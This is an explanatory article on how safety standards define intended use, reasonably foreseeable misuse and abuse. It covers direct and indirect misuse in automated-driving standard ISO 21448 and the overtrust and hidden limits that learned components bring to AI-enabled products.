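# Reasonably foreseeable misuse of AI-enabled products: direct and indirect misuse in safety engineering

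## Intended use, foreseeable misuse and abuse

In safety engineering, reasonably foreseeable misuse is the use of a product in a way that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, someone who stands on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb is misusing the chair in this sense. The maker can predict that some buyers will do this even though they know the chair is made for sitting. The designer therefore has to consider whether the seat will hold an adult standing on its front edge, and whether the chair will tip.

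The same reasoning applies to products that contain artificial intelligence, such as a car that steers itself within its lane while the driver watches the road. Much of what is new in these products is in their learned components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data by machine learning instead of writing it out as rules. To build a component that recognises lane markings, engineers run a training algorithm on many example images, and the algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs match the right answers.

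The vocabulary for misuse is older than these products. Most of it goes back to a short guide for people who write safety standards.

### The definitions in Guide 51

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish Guide 51. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), is for committees that draft standards for particular kinds of product, though designers and regulators can use it too. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

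Misuse can change any of these quantities. Standing on the chair exposes a person to a hazard (a fall from height) that sitting would not. Standing on it with both hands full changes a different quantity, because the person can no longer grab the worktop if the chair tips. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard, draws a similar distinction between direct and indirect misuse.

Intended use is use in line with the information that comes with the product. For products without such information, such as most kitchen chairs, ISO/IEC rely on "generally understood patterns of usage". Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. This definition does not mention the user's motives, what the user knew, or the law, and most of the later disagreement stems from these omissions.

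The guide sets no numerical threshold for "readily predictable". It directs drafters to uses that are predictable from "the collective experience of the end user population". The test is therefore what users as a group are known to do, and a supplier is not excused by having failed to imagine it. Committees should gather evidence that includes accident and injury data, recall histories, studies of human behaviour and feedback from users. ISO/IEC warn that the absence of past incidents does not necessarily imply a low risk. They also say that designers should take known, predictable behaviour into account even if suppliers object that customers don't use the product as they should.

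A note to the definition extends "human behaviour" to all types of users, such as older people, children and people with disabilities, because they may encounter the product whether or not the supplier had them in mind. Vulnerable consumers are often unable to understand the hazard or the risk, and ISO/IEC also count low literacy and lack of access to safety information as sources of vulnerability. An employer can train people and insist on protective equipment, but this might not happen in a home. Which behaviour is predictable therefore depends on who may come into contact with the product. Hardly any adult drinks bleach by choice, but a toddler may, and the guide mentions swallowed bleach as a misuse for which instructions might give a remedy. For the same reason, the guide's procedure identifies the likely users before it considers intended use, misuse and hazards.

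None of this requires a supplier to make misuse harmless. In the guide's terms, safety is freedom from intolerable risk, and tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values.

### How the wording changed

The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), defined foreseeable misuse differently. It meant use under conditions or for purposes that the supplier did not intend but that may happen, either "induced by the design of the product" in combination with common human behaviour, or as a result of such behaviour. The 1990 definition of intended use took account of the supplier's publicity as well as the instructions.

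Both features disappeared in the second edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), which introduced the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour" and tied intended use simply to information from the supplier. The foreword records a technical revision but gives no reason for the change. The 2014 edition kept the new phrase and added the notes on users and the fallback for products without instructions. Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, still carries the 1999 wording.

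The loss of the words about design is somewhat regrettable, because they prompted engineers to look for product features that cause misuse. A car that holds its lane faultlessly for an hour gives its driver a reason to stop watching, and the 1990 wording included that effect of the design in the definition of misuse. The later wording still covers the driver's inattention, because a designer can predict it, so the scope has probably not shrunk by much. But the definition now focuses on human behaviour, and readers have to infer the product's contribution.

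ISO/IEC guidance addressed vulnerable users well before 2014. The 1990 text told drafters that foreseeable misuse may call for special attention to the very young, the elderly and the disabled, and the 1999 text included user groups in the first step of its procedure. In 2014, ISO/IEC attached the point to the definition itself. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Revised Guidance Document Covering the Inclusion of Safety* (2014), an announcement by the American standards institute, presented an increased focus on people with disabilities, older people and children as a feature of the third edition.

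### Machinery and medical devices

Committees for particular industries have adapted the definition. ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), replaces "supplier" with "designer", limits harm to people, and defines intended use by the instructions, with no fallback on common patterns of use. Its definition has no note on children or disability, but under a separate clause the designer should consider users' sex, age, dominant hand and physical limits, as well as apprentices, visitors and children who might come near the machine. The standard also includes the assumption that a hazard on a machine will eventually lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures.

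ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the October 2025 draft of a forthcoming second edition, keeps the definition unchanged and lists behaviours a designer should expect. They include reflex reactions when something goes wrong, lapses of concentration, taking the "path of least resistance", and responses to pressure to keep the machine running in all circumstances. The draft also includes limits on the use of AI, such as the type of training data, among the limits of a machine. An operator who feeds an AI-enabled machine a kind of material missing from its training data could exceed those limits without any sign that this had happened.

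The current draft excludes misuse from the risk assessment if it is illegal or does not come from readily predictable behaviour, although designers must still consider cyber threats that could affect safety. ISO put this exclusion in a note in the December 2024 draft and has since moved it into the main text. Publication is forecast for April 2027.

The governing text for medical devices is ISO 14971, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), which ISO confirmed without a new edition in March 2025. It defines foreseeable misuse by reference to the manufacturer's intention, and gives lay and professional users as examples of "all types of users". A second note adds that foreseeable misuse "can be intentional or unintentional", which Guide 51 does not specify. The companion guidance, ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), covers slips, lapses, mistakes, deliberate misuse, and the deliberate use of a device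 for some other medical purpose. The causes it lists include a poor working culture, a weak sense of the risk, and unclear procedures.

The everyday sense of "misuse" suggests blame, so it is a bad guide to the technical sense, which includes deliberately standing on a chair.

### The European scheme of 2021

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, tried in 2021 to bring these vocabularies closer together. CEN-CENELEC's *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021) sorts the uses of a product into four groups:

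- Intended use follows the manufacturer's information, which includes labels, instructions, any user training, and promotional and sales material.
- Other expected use goes beyond that information without being misuse. Maintenance of a medical device is an example.
- Reasonably foreseeable misuse goes against the information, but the manufacturer could know of it or anticipate it, and it results from lawful and readily predictable behaviour.
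- Abuse is use that the manufacturer could not reasonably anticipate, or use that the user fully knows to be unlawful.

The definition of intended use thus includes publicity again, two decades after it was dropped from Guide 51. The larger novelty is the use of good faith and lawfulness as tests to separate foreseeable misuse from abuse. Foreseeable misuse may be deliberate, but the user is still trying to use the product honestly, whereas an abuser acts in bad faith. Manufacturers and committees need not plan for abuse, except in fields such as security.

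Some limit of this kind is necessary. A maker of kitchen knives can predict that a few customers will stab somebody, but no standard could sensibly hold the designer responsible for that. The good-faith test handles this case well. The lawfulness test is harder to defend when the user breaks a rule but means no harm. Suppose a driver reads messages on a handheld phone while the car keeps its lane, in a country that forbids this. The behaviour is highly predictable, and under the text of Guide 51 it is foreseeable misuse. Under the European scheme, it is abuse if the driver knows the law, and the manufacturer may ignore it. In a country with a laxer traffic code, the same act in the same car could be foreseeable misuse.

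The short description of abuse covers use that is unforeseeable or malicious, so it includes a well-meaning owner who finds a use nobody could have imagined. The explanation beneath it, however, reserves the label for bad faith. It would be clearer to separate unforeseeable use from malicious use, since only malicious use reflects on the user's character.

CEN and CENELEC offered the scheme as "common understandings", not definitions. They left each committee to decide whether its standard should cover foreseeable misuse, and suggested the text as possible input to a revision of Guide 51, which has been under periodic review since October 2024, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014). The terms are still used inconsistently. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a short statement by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work,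 treats "expected use" as another name for foreseeable misuse. The European scheme does not count expected use as misuse. The EU's AI Act has its own definition of foreseeable misuse, which also covers interaction with other systems.

### Abnormal use in medical usability

IEC 62366-1, IEC's *Medical devices* (2015), sets out a process for designing controls, displays and instructions so that people make fewer dangerous errors with them. It divides use into normal and abnormal. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, breaks the definition of abnormal use into three conditions: the user consciously acts or fails to act, this violates normal use, and the behaviour is "beyond any further reasonable means of user interface-related risk control". Examples include sabotage and deliberately disregarding safety information.

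The last condition looks odd because it makes the classification of a user's act depend on what the manufacturer could do about it. The Johner Institute says it does not know why the committees included it. A plausible explanation is that the standard concerns user interfaces, so another process has to handle behaviour that no interface can influence. The IEC describes the limit in much the same way, saying that the usability process can identify risks from abnormal use but does not assess or reduce them.

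ISO's guidance on medical risk management gives the example of a device designed for a single use. The manufacturer foresees that some people will reuse it and puts warnings in the documents. Usability testing then shows that users would understand the warnings, but that some would probably reuse the device anyway. This reuse can count as abnormal use, so the usability engineers need not address it further. It is also reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the manufacturer must still analyse the risk and may have to control it by means outside the interface. A syringe plunger that locks after one injection would be one such control.

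Abnormal use therefore falls outside one engineering process, but the manufacturer may still be responsible for it. The European scheme makes this distinction easy to miss by calling abuse "similar" to abnormal use. American practice adds to the confusion because, according to Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating*, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance limits abnormal use to abuse or sabotage, a much narrower class than the international standard's.

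### Three cases at the boundary

The differences are easiest to see in specific acts. A clinician enters a laboratory value in the wrong unit. A patient shares a lancet with the family, although the instructions say it is for single use. A driver fixes a substitute hand to the steering wheel so that the car's "hands on wheel" check keeps passing.

| Case | Guide 51 | CEN-CENELEC scheme | IEC 62366-1 |
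|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit (honest slip) | Foreseeable misuse | Foreseeable misuse | Error within normal use |
| Shared lancet (knowing shortcut) | Foreseeable misuse | Foreseeable misuse, if lawful and in good faith | Abnormal use, if no interface could prevent it |
| Substitute hand (defeat device) | Foreseeable misuse, if readily predictable | Probably abuse | Abnormal use, if the standard covered cars |

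Engineers have nearly the same duty to deal with a slip, such as using the wrong unit, whether they call it misuse or an error in normal use.

The choice of document starts to matter with the lancet. The Johner Institute uses this case to show that the usability standard assumes a good user who forgets or misunderstands, while ISO 14971 also allows for a bad user who ignores the instructions in predictable ways. As a contrast, it describes a surgeon who uses a disposable general-surgery scalpel for experimental microsurgery on nerves, which no manufacturer could reasonably foresee. It also proposes that an act which has happened once should count as reasonably foreseeable. That seems too strict, since a single freak event hardly makes behaviour "readily predictable", but it is a good reason to read incident reports. The institute has a stronger case when it warns manufacturers not to confuse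 what they failed to anticipate with what nobody could have foreseen.

The standards differ most over the substitute hand. Guide 51 has never excluded deliberate defeat of a safeguard. The 1990 edition called for warnings about the risks of making protective means ineffective, and the 2014 edition ranks safer design above guards partly because people can violate guards. Under those texts, the only question is whether the misuse is predictable. If drivers can buy a substitute hand or make one from household objects, a car maker can predict that some will. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), ISO 21448, by contrast, classes an intentional action that clearly violates the system's intended use as "feature abuse" and excludes it from scope, with the substitute hand as the example. In medical practice, a hospital technician who disables a ventilator's alarms does something similar. This counts as abnormal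 use, but under ISO 14971 the risk stays in the analysis if the manufacturer could foresee it.

One argument for the exclusion is that people can find a new way to trick each new detector, and a designer can't prevent them all. But these tricks may also harm other road users, who never agreed to them, and if a dummy hand can satisfy a check, the problem is partly a weakness in the check.

ISO's wording has also changed. The 2019 forerunner of the road-vehicle standard reserved "feature abuse" for intentional alteration of the system's operation. A driver who knowingly looks away from the road for a minute alters nothing, so engineers still had to account for that behavior. Under the 2022 wording, whether they have to depends on how clear a violation the behavior is.

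## Direct and indirect misuse in ISO 21448

After setting abuse aside, ISO 21448 divides the remaining misuse by its effect on the car. Direct misuse can contribute to dangerous behaviour by the system. Indirect misuse cannot, but it makes that behaviour harder to control or its result more severe. This division is part of a wider model of how a car can hurt people while every part is working.

### Danger without a fault

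Car makers already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262. It deals with functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as those due to a short circuit or a software bug. The 2011 edition expressly excluded "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when it works as specified. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), no longer states this exclusion, but its scope is still limited to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour.

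This leaves out hazards that arise when nothing is broken. The forerunner of ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), gives the example of a car whose automatic emergency braking system scans the road ahead with radar. A manhole cover or a drinks can returns an echo, the software takes it for an obstacle, and the car brakes hard in heavy traffic. The driver behind may hit the car, even though the echo was real and the software processed it as designed.

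ISO 21448 covers this gap by addressing the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. The standard applies to systems that must understand their surroundings through complex sensors and algorithms, and ISO considers such insufficiencies particularly relevant to machine learning. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on error analysis for AI-enabled driving automation, states that ISO 26262 does not sufficiently cover the insufficiencies of AI components, while ISO 21448 explicitly includes them.

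### Who has to watch the road

Whether a behaviour is misuse depends on what the driver is required to do. ISO takes its levels of driving automation from the engineering association SAE International. A Level 1 system helps with steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both, but the driver must watch the road throughout and respond to whatever happens. A Level 3 system controls steering and speed and watches the road, but a user must be ready to take over when it reaches a limit. Level 4 and 5 systems do not need a user on standby.

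Up to Level 4, a system works only within its operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for. These may include the type of road, the weather and the car's speed. A Level 5 system has no such limits.

Reading a magazine for five minutes is misuse of a Level 2 system, because safety depends on the driver noticing the system's errors. At Level 3 it may be intended use, provided the driver can take over in time. Sleeping is a problem at both levels. At Level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe state without waking anyone, so sleep removes no safeguard as long as the car stays within its operational design domain.

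### From insufficiency to harm

The causal model starts with a functional insufficiency, which can be a gap in the specification or a limit of performance. In ISO's example of a gap, an adaptive cruise control lets the car get too close to the one in front because its specification of following distance is incomplete. Another system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. Limits of performance include a sensor's range and the available computing power.

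An insufficiency may do no harm for years, until a triggering condition activates it. Suppose a car on a highway brakes because it misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle. The insufficiency is the car's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that made it misclassify that sign.

The result is hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle, which doesn't always cause an injury. Unwanted braking on an empty road, for example, hurts nobody. Harm occurs only when the behaviour happens in a scenario where it can hurt someone, such as when a car is following closely, and the people involved fail to control the event. ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm through timely reactions, whether by the driver, passengers or others near the car. With unwanted braking, controllability depends mostly on the driver behind.

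Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", although ISO 21448 uses the phrase to define hazards, triggering conditions and insufficiencies. Inferring its meaning from those terms makes the definitions circular. They propose defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, as in Guide 51, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. This small change removes the circularity. They also point out that behaviour includes omissions. For example, a car that fails to drop back from a truck with sheets of ice on its roof is behaving hazardously, even though it is only carrying on as before.

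### The definition and its four examples

Clause 3.17 of ISO 21448 defines misuse as "usage in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider". The notes exclude abuse and mention overconfidence in the system as a possible cause. People other than the driver can also misuse the system. One of the standard's examples concerns a passenger, and an overview table in the introduction extends foreseeable misuse to other people on the road.

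The notes then give two examples of each class:

- **Direct:** A driver activates a function intended for the highway in a city, and the car does not detect and react to a stop sign.
- **Direct:** A driver activates an automated system outside the operational design domain given in the user manual.
- **Indirect:** A driver falls asleep while using a hands-free Level 2 highway assistant that has known perception problems and needs constant supervision.
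- **Indirect:** A passenger unbuckles the seat belt while the car is driving itself.

Direct misuse is a potential triggering condition. It becomes an actual one when engineers establish that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour, and it may be only part of the trigger. For example, the highway function may work well on a city street with no junctions, so its limitation shows only when a driver uses it in the city and the car reaches a stop sign.

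The sleeping driver has no such effect on the system. The assistant would make the same perception error with an alert driver, but an alert driver might correct it. The missing seat belt doesn't affect the driving either, but it makes a crash worse for the passenger. ISO therefore tells engineers to consider indirect misuse in combination with each hazardous behaviour, while direct misuse belongs in the search for triggers.

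Misuse counts as direct or indirect whether or not the maker has installed a countermeasure. Trying to activate the function outside its domain is direct misuse even if the car can locate itself and keeps the function off. Falling asleep is indirect misuse even if a monitoring system detects this and wakes the driver. This rule keeps misuse in the analysis after a safeguard is added. The lock on activation fails if the car's map is out of date or its position is wrong by the width of a slip road. Engineers will only look for such weaknesses if the misuse is still on their list.

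The rule also explains an awkward phrase in ISO's definitions. A functional insufficiency is something that contributes to hazardous behaviour or to an "inability to prevent or detect and mitigate" foreseeable indirect misuse. The first half covers a lock that wrongly allows activation in a city, because the lock helps to cause hazardous behaviour. A camera that fails to detect a sleeping driver doesn't make the car do anything dangerous, so its weakness counts as a functional insufficiency only because of the second half.

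Indirect misuse can also determine whether engineers pursue a hazard. Putze and colleagues explain that in the initial risk evaluation under ISO 21448, engineers check only whether severity and controllability are zero, where a controllability rating of zero means "controllable in general". Engineers must set an acceptance criterion for the risk unless either rating is zero. A driver with both hands on the wheel can easily resist a mistaken tug from a lane-keeping system. But in its 2019 worked example, ISO assumed that drivers might rely on the function and let go of the wheel, so it did not accept the hazard as controllable. Putze and colleagues doubt that such a coarse scale is adequate and criticise the lack of any general reason for dropping the finer grades of ISO 26262.

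### How foreseeable is "reasonably foreseeable"?

ISO 21448 defines 34 terms, including "misuse" (clause 3.17) but not "reasonably foreseeable". It refers engineers to ISO 26262-1 for other vocabulary. Its definition of misuse also omits Guide 51's reference to readily predictable human behaviour.

In *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver applicable for Highly Automated Driving*, Patel, Jung and Cakir (2025) interpret foreseeable misuse as misuse that one can anticipate from the best knowledge of the system's design and the driver's behaviour. This interpretation is useful because it includes the design, but it is narrower than ISO's because it considers only the driver.

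The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires that an active system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, warn that developers and authorities may disagree about what this means. To reduce such disagreement, they propose calling a scenario reasonably foreseeable if the likelihood of encountering it per hour of driving exceeds a numerical threshold. They estimate from recorded traffic how often a kind of scenario occurs and how its details vary, then choose a range of details so that scenarios outside the range are no more frequent than the threshold.

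If, hypothetically, other cars cut in twice an hour and the threshold is one event in 10,000 hours, the developer may disregard only the most extreme cut-ins, about one in 20,000.

Their method concerns traffic and would be harder to apply to misuse. Before a system goes on sale, there are few recordings of ordinary owners using it. The frequency of misuse also depends on the design, since drivers can rarely activate a function in town if the car usually prevents it.

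### A faulty trajectory and an inattentive driver

ISO illustrates the whole model with a Level 2 highway assistant that includes a camera to detect driver inattention. The assistant has two separate insufficiencies. Under one triggering condition, its perception of the road fails and the car follows an incorrect trajectory. Under another, the camera fails to detect that the driver is inattentive.

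In ISO's simplified case, harm requires three things to coincide:

1. The driver is inattentive and does not notice the car's error in time to correct it. This is the indirect misuse.
2. The condition that defeats the monitoring camera is present, so the system does not detect the inattention and respond in time.
3. The condition that causes the trajectory error is present.

For example, lane markings that cross before a construction zone might cause the system to steer the wrong way while the driver is not watching the road and sunglasses hide the driver's eyes from the camera. With clear markings, there would be no steering error. If one occurs, an attentive driver can correct it, and a camera with a clear view of the driver's eyes lets the system bring an inattentive driver's attention back to the road.

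The two insufficiencies belong to the product, so the inattention is not one of them. It is an event the product should be able to prevent or catch. Engineers who treat the crash simply as a driver's mistake will miss the weakness in the camera, and those who investigate only the steering error may miss it too.

### The numbers

The following figures are invented. Suppose the assistant makes one trajectory error every 10,000 km, the driver is inattentive 10% of the time, the camera misses 20% of that inattention, and half of the errors that occur during undetected inattention end in a crash. Assume also that attentive or alerted drivers always correct the error.

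Over a million kilometres, the car makes 100 trajectory errors. The driver is inattentive during 10 of them, and the camera misses the inattention in 2 of those. One of the two ends in a crash, so the rate is one crash per million kilometres.

Now suppose that the camera still misses 20% of inattention on average, but 60% when trajectory errors occur. Low sun could cause this, because it dazzles the camera that looks at the road and makes drivers put on sunglasses that prevent the camera inside from detecting inattention. Of the 10 errors with an inattentive driver, the system now misses the inattention in 6, and 3 of those end in a crash, which is triple the previous rate.

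The average gives no warning of this. In a million kilometres, the driver is inattentive for about 100,000 km, and the errors that matter occupy only ten brief moments of that distance. A test that measures the camera over ordinary driving could correctly report a miss rate of 20%. The calculation needs the miss rate given that the car is making an error and the driver is inattentive:

crash rate = error rate × P(inattentive, given an error) × P(missed, given both) × P(crash, given all three)

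Multiplying the overall averages is valid only if the conditions are independent. Drivers may be more or less attentive at the critical moments than they are on average. They might look up when they see roadworks, which would lower the risk, or a long smooth stretch might have made them less attentive just before the error.

Functional safety engineers face a similar problem when parts fail. Semiconductor Engineering's online glossary *ISO 26262* gives the standard's definition of dependent failures as those whose joint probability is not "the simple product of the unconditional probabilities". Nothing in the example above has failed in that sense, but its joint probability also can't be found by simply multiplying the unconditional probabilities.

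An annex to ISO 21448 uses a similar product of probabilities to decide how much testing is enough. Engineers divide an acceptable rate of harm by the probabilities that the hazardous behaviour occurs in a dangerous scenario, that nobody controls it, and that the result is severe. This gives the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. If the behaviour occurs at random, engineers can show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than this by driving about three times the average distance between occurrences at the tolerable rate without seeing one.

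The table applies this to the invented assistant, with a target of at most one crash per million kilometres.

| Inattention missed when errors occur | Crashes per million km at one error per 10,000 km | Tolerable error rate | Error-free test distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 per 10,000 km | about 30,000 km |
| 60% | 3 | 1 per 30,000 km | about 90,000 km |
| 100% (no monitoring) | 5 | 1 per 50,000 km | about 150,000 km |

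The method is appealing because testing directly for crashes would take about three million crash-free kilometres. But a developer who wrongly assumes independence would stop testing after 30,000 km instead of the required 90,000 km. The camera also prevents only two crashes per million kilometres, half the expected four.

Putze and colleagues make three objections to the annex. First, its formula omits some necessary conditions, so the probability of severe harm, for example, does not depend on which hazardous behaviour preceded the harm. Second, it covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several may lead to the same harm and engineers would have to add up their contributions. Third, it treats the later probabilities as known from field data, even though they vary with the system, since a car whose routing favours highways will meet different dangers from one whose routing doesn't.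 This last objection matters particularly for misuse, because an inattention figure from drivers of one car may not apply to drivers of a smoother one.

### Hard cases

One way to classify a difficult case is to imagine the same situation without the misuse. If the hazardous behaviour disappears, the misuse was direct. If it remains but people would have had a better chance of avoiding or surviving it, the misuse was indirect.

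Mode confusion is the hardest case for this check. Suppose a driver presses the button for lane keeping, doesn't notice that the system has stayed off, and lets go of the wheel, so the car drifts out of its lane. The car would not have drifted without the driver's mistake, which suggests direct misuse, but the system is behaving as it should when switched off.

ISO 21448 states that mode confusion can lead directly to a hazard but doesn't list it among the examples in clause 3.17. Direct misuse seems the better classification, provided that "behaviour" covers the whole vehicle and includes omissions. The insufficiency is then probably in the display or the button, which let the driver mistake which mode was active. Some engineers may prefer to record the case as poor interface design, which the standard's introduction lists separately from misuse. The choice makes little difference to safety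 as long as someone fixes the display.

The answer reverses if the system was on, stopped detecting the lane markings, and switched itself off with only a faint change of icon while the driver was reading a message. This switch-off is the hazardous behaviour, because it would have happened with an attentive driver too. The reading is indirect misuse because it delays the driver's response.

Pressing the accelerator while expecting automatic braking can also be either direct or indirect misuse. Suppose a firm press on the accelerator overrides emergency braking, so that a driver can cancel braking for a harmless object such as a drinks can. A driver approaches a stationary queue and keeps pressing, confident that the car will stop by itself. If the system had detected the queue and would have braked, the press prevented the braking, and the misuse is direct. If the system had not detected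 the queue, it would not have braked anyway. The press only raised the impact speed and shortened the time to react, so the misuse is indirect.

The two crashes look identical from outside, so an engineer needs the car's records to tell whether the system had detected the queue. Engineers would re-examine the override after the first crash and improve detection after the second.

Under ISO's definitions, a specification can itself be insufficient, and ISO notes that the intended behaviour "might not match the driver's expectation". If many drivers expect the car to brake with their foot on the accelerator, the specification has a gap. This is a possible reply if the maker objects that the override worked as specified in the first crash and so the system did nothing hazardous.

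The same act can be both direct and indirect misuse. ISO gives a driver asleep in a Level 2 car as an example of indirect misuse, which is correct when the system makes a perception error on the highway. But if the highway ends and the system keeps running on an ordinary road because it relies on the driver to take over, the driver's failure to do so is also direct misuse. It helped put the system outside its domain and is part of the trigger for any error the system makes there.

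A countermeasure can give the same misuse a second role. If the car detects the sleeping driver and responds by stopping in a fast lane, sleep has triggered a new hazardous behaviour. The original classification still holds for the perception error, as ISO's rule about countermeasures requires, but the stop needs its own entry. Since ISO defines direct and indirect misuse by their causal relationship to the hazardous behaviour, it makes sense to classify each pair of misuse and hazardous behaviour rather than give each misuse a single classification.

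### From the 2019 version to the 2022 edition

The 2019 forerunner, ISO/PAS 21448, covered both direct and indirect misuse without using those terms. Engineers had to consider misuse together with hazardous behaviour when they looked for dangerous events. They also had to consider it as a possible trigger of that behaviour. ISO placed misuse at three points in the notes to its diagram of the causal model. Using a highway function in a city could bring about a scenario in which the car missed a red light. Mode confusion could lead straight to a hazard. A driver's failure to supervise the system could be why nobody controlled the event.

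A draft of the next edition, previewed on GlobalSpec, used the terms "direct" and "indirect" in its scope. It defined indirect misuse as misuse that prevents the driver from controlling the hazardous behaviour. That definition would not cover the unbuckled passenger, who does not stop anyone from controlling that behaviour. In the published edition, ISO moved the distinction to the notes on misuse, added severity, and supplied the four examples. It also extended the scope from a focus on emergency systems and Levels 1 and 2 to all levels of driving automation, which makes passengers' behaviour more important.

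The 2022 edition also changed the definition of SOTIF, though less conspicuously. In 2019, SOTIF meant the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies "or from reasonably foreseeable misuse by persons". The 2022 definition omits this reference to misuse, although foreseeable misuse remains within the standard's scope. The standard now treats misuse either as a trigger that activates an insufficiency or as something the system should have prevented or caught. In both cases the engineer has to look for a weakness in the product, which restores some of the attention to design that Guide 51 lost after its 1990 edition.

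The change also has a drawback. If a driver falls asleep in a car with no monitoring camera, an engineer can find an insufficiency only by arguing that the specification should have included a camera. ISO allows that argument because a specification can be insufficient by being incomplete.

These definitions may change again, because ISO's catalogue lists both *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) and ISO 26262-1 as due for revision.

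## How learned components change foreseeable misuse

When a product learns part of its behavior from data, its weaknesses and the ways people misuse it are harder to predict. The maker may not know the limits of safe use, and people may rely on the product in ways that don't match its real performance.

### Limits hidden in the training data

Some limits of a learned component depend on the examples in its training data, and even the engineers who built it may not know what those limits are. In contrast, somebody chose the 5 kg limit of a kitchen scale, and the maker can print it on the front.

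BSI/AAMI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), a British and American guide for medical device makers, gives the example of software meant to tell wolves from huskies. The training photographs of wolves often had snow in the background, and the software relied on the snow instead of the differences between the animals.

Suppose a company had sold this software to farmers as a wolf alarm. A farmer could follow every instruction about lighting and distance, and the alarm might still fail to detect a wolf on bare grass. The developers could not have warned about grass in the manual, because they believed they had taught the software to recognise wolves.

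The farmer followed the supplier's information, so relying on the alarm was not misuse under Guide 51. The failure is a functional insufficiency, with the missing snow as its triggering condition. A maker could formally turn the farmer's use into misuse by adding a line to the manual, such as "use only with images similar to the training data". But the farmer can't judge that similarity, and the maker can judge it only in part, so the line would do little to improve safety.

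Collecting more data does not necessarily solve the problem. ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), warns that a model will be incorrect if its training data omits important cases, and that reinforcing it with more known instances can steer it away from real but less frequent behaviour. This matters for misuse because data from ordinary use will contain many examples of proper use and few of the odd things some people do with the product.

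Guide 51 relies on what users as a group are known to do, but BSI/AAMI point out that there may be little real-world experience with technology similar to an AI-enabled device. Makers are then more likely to miss a hazard or underestimate the risk.

### Why good performance breeds overtrust

Overtrust is relying on a system more than its performance justifies. Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023), a software company's summary of the American edition of the BSI/AAMI guide, lists four possible causes. Users may have too much confidence in the application, underestimate the risks, have too little confidence in themselves, or be too busy to check the output. A hospital could therefore create overtrust by cutting staff, even if the software stays the same.

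The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias, a closely related term, as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that this bias leads to in clinical work. A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

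Good average performance encourages both. A doctor who has checked 500 correct outputs has a sound reason to expect that the next one will be correct too, and checking takes time. But if people check less as a product improves, some or all of the improvement can be lost. Assuming that doctors add no errors of their own:

uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

In a hypothetical example, an old diagnostic tool is wrong in 4% of cases and doctors catch 90% of its errors, so 4 errors in every 1,000 cases get through. A new tool is wrong in only 1% of cases, but doctors trust it more and catch only half of its errors, so 5 in 1,000 get through. Patients are slightly worse off even though the new tool makes a quarter as many errors. The new tool improves safety only if doctors catch more than 60% of its errors.

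By the same formula, overtrust matters less when the tool is rarely wrong. If the new tool were wrong in just 0.4% of cases, doctors could stop checking altogether and still do no worse than with the old one.

### Errors that do not look like errors

How many errors people catch depends partly on whether they can tell where to look. Human colleagues tend to make mistakes in difficult cases, and they often hesitate first. A learned component can fail in a case any person would find easy, and its output may look the same as usual. Someone who assumes the wolf alarm struggles with the same pictures people do will check the dark and blurred ones and skip the clear photograph of a wolf on grass.

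Systems that generate text could make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves. None of the studies it identified tested this directly.

Having the software explain its answers does not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increases trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. A plausible explanation gives users another reason to believe a wrong answer.

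### Another meaning of "misuse"

Researchers who study people and automation often use "misuse" in a different sense. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines "misuse" as over-reliance on automation, "disuse" as neglecting or underusing it, and "abuse" as designers and managers automating a task without due regard for how this affects people's performance.

In product safety, misuse does not depend on how much the user relies on the product. A radiologist who strongly distrusts the software but uploads the wrong kind of image is misusing it in this sense, but not in Parasuraman and Riley's sense of over-reliance. Most of what they call misuse would be indirect misuse in ISO 21448, since people who over-rely on a product usually fail to notice or correct an error.

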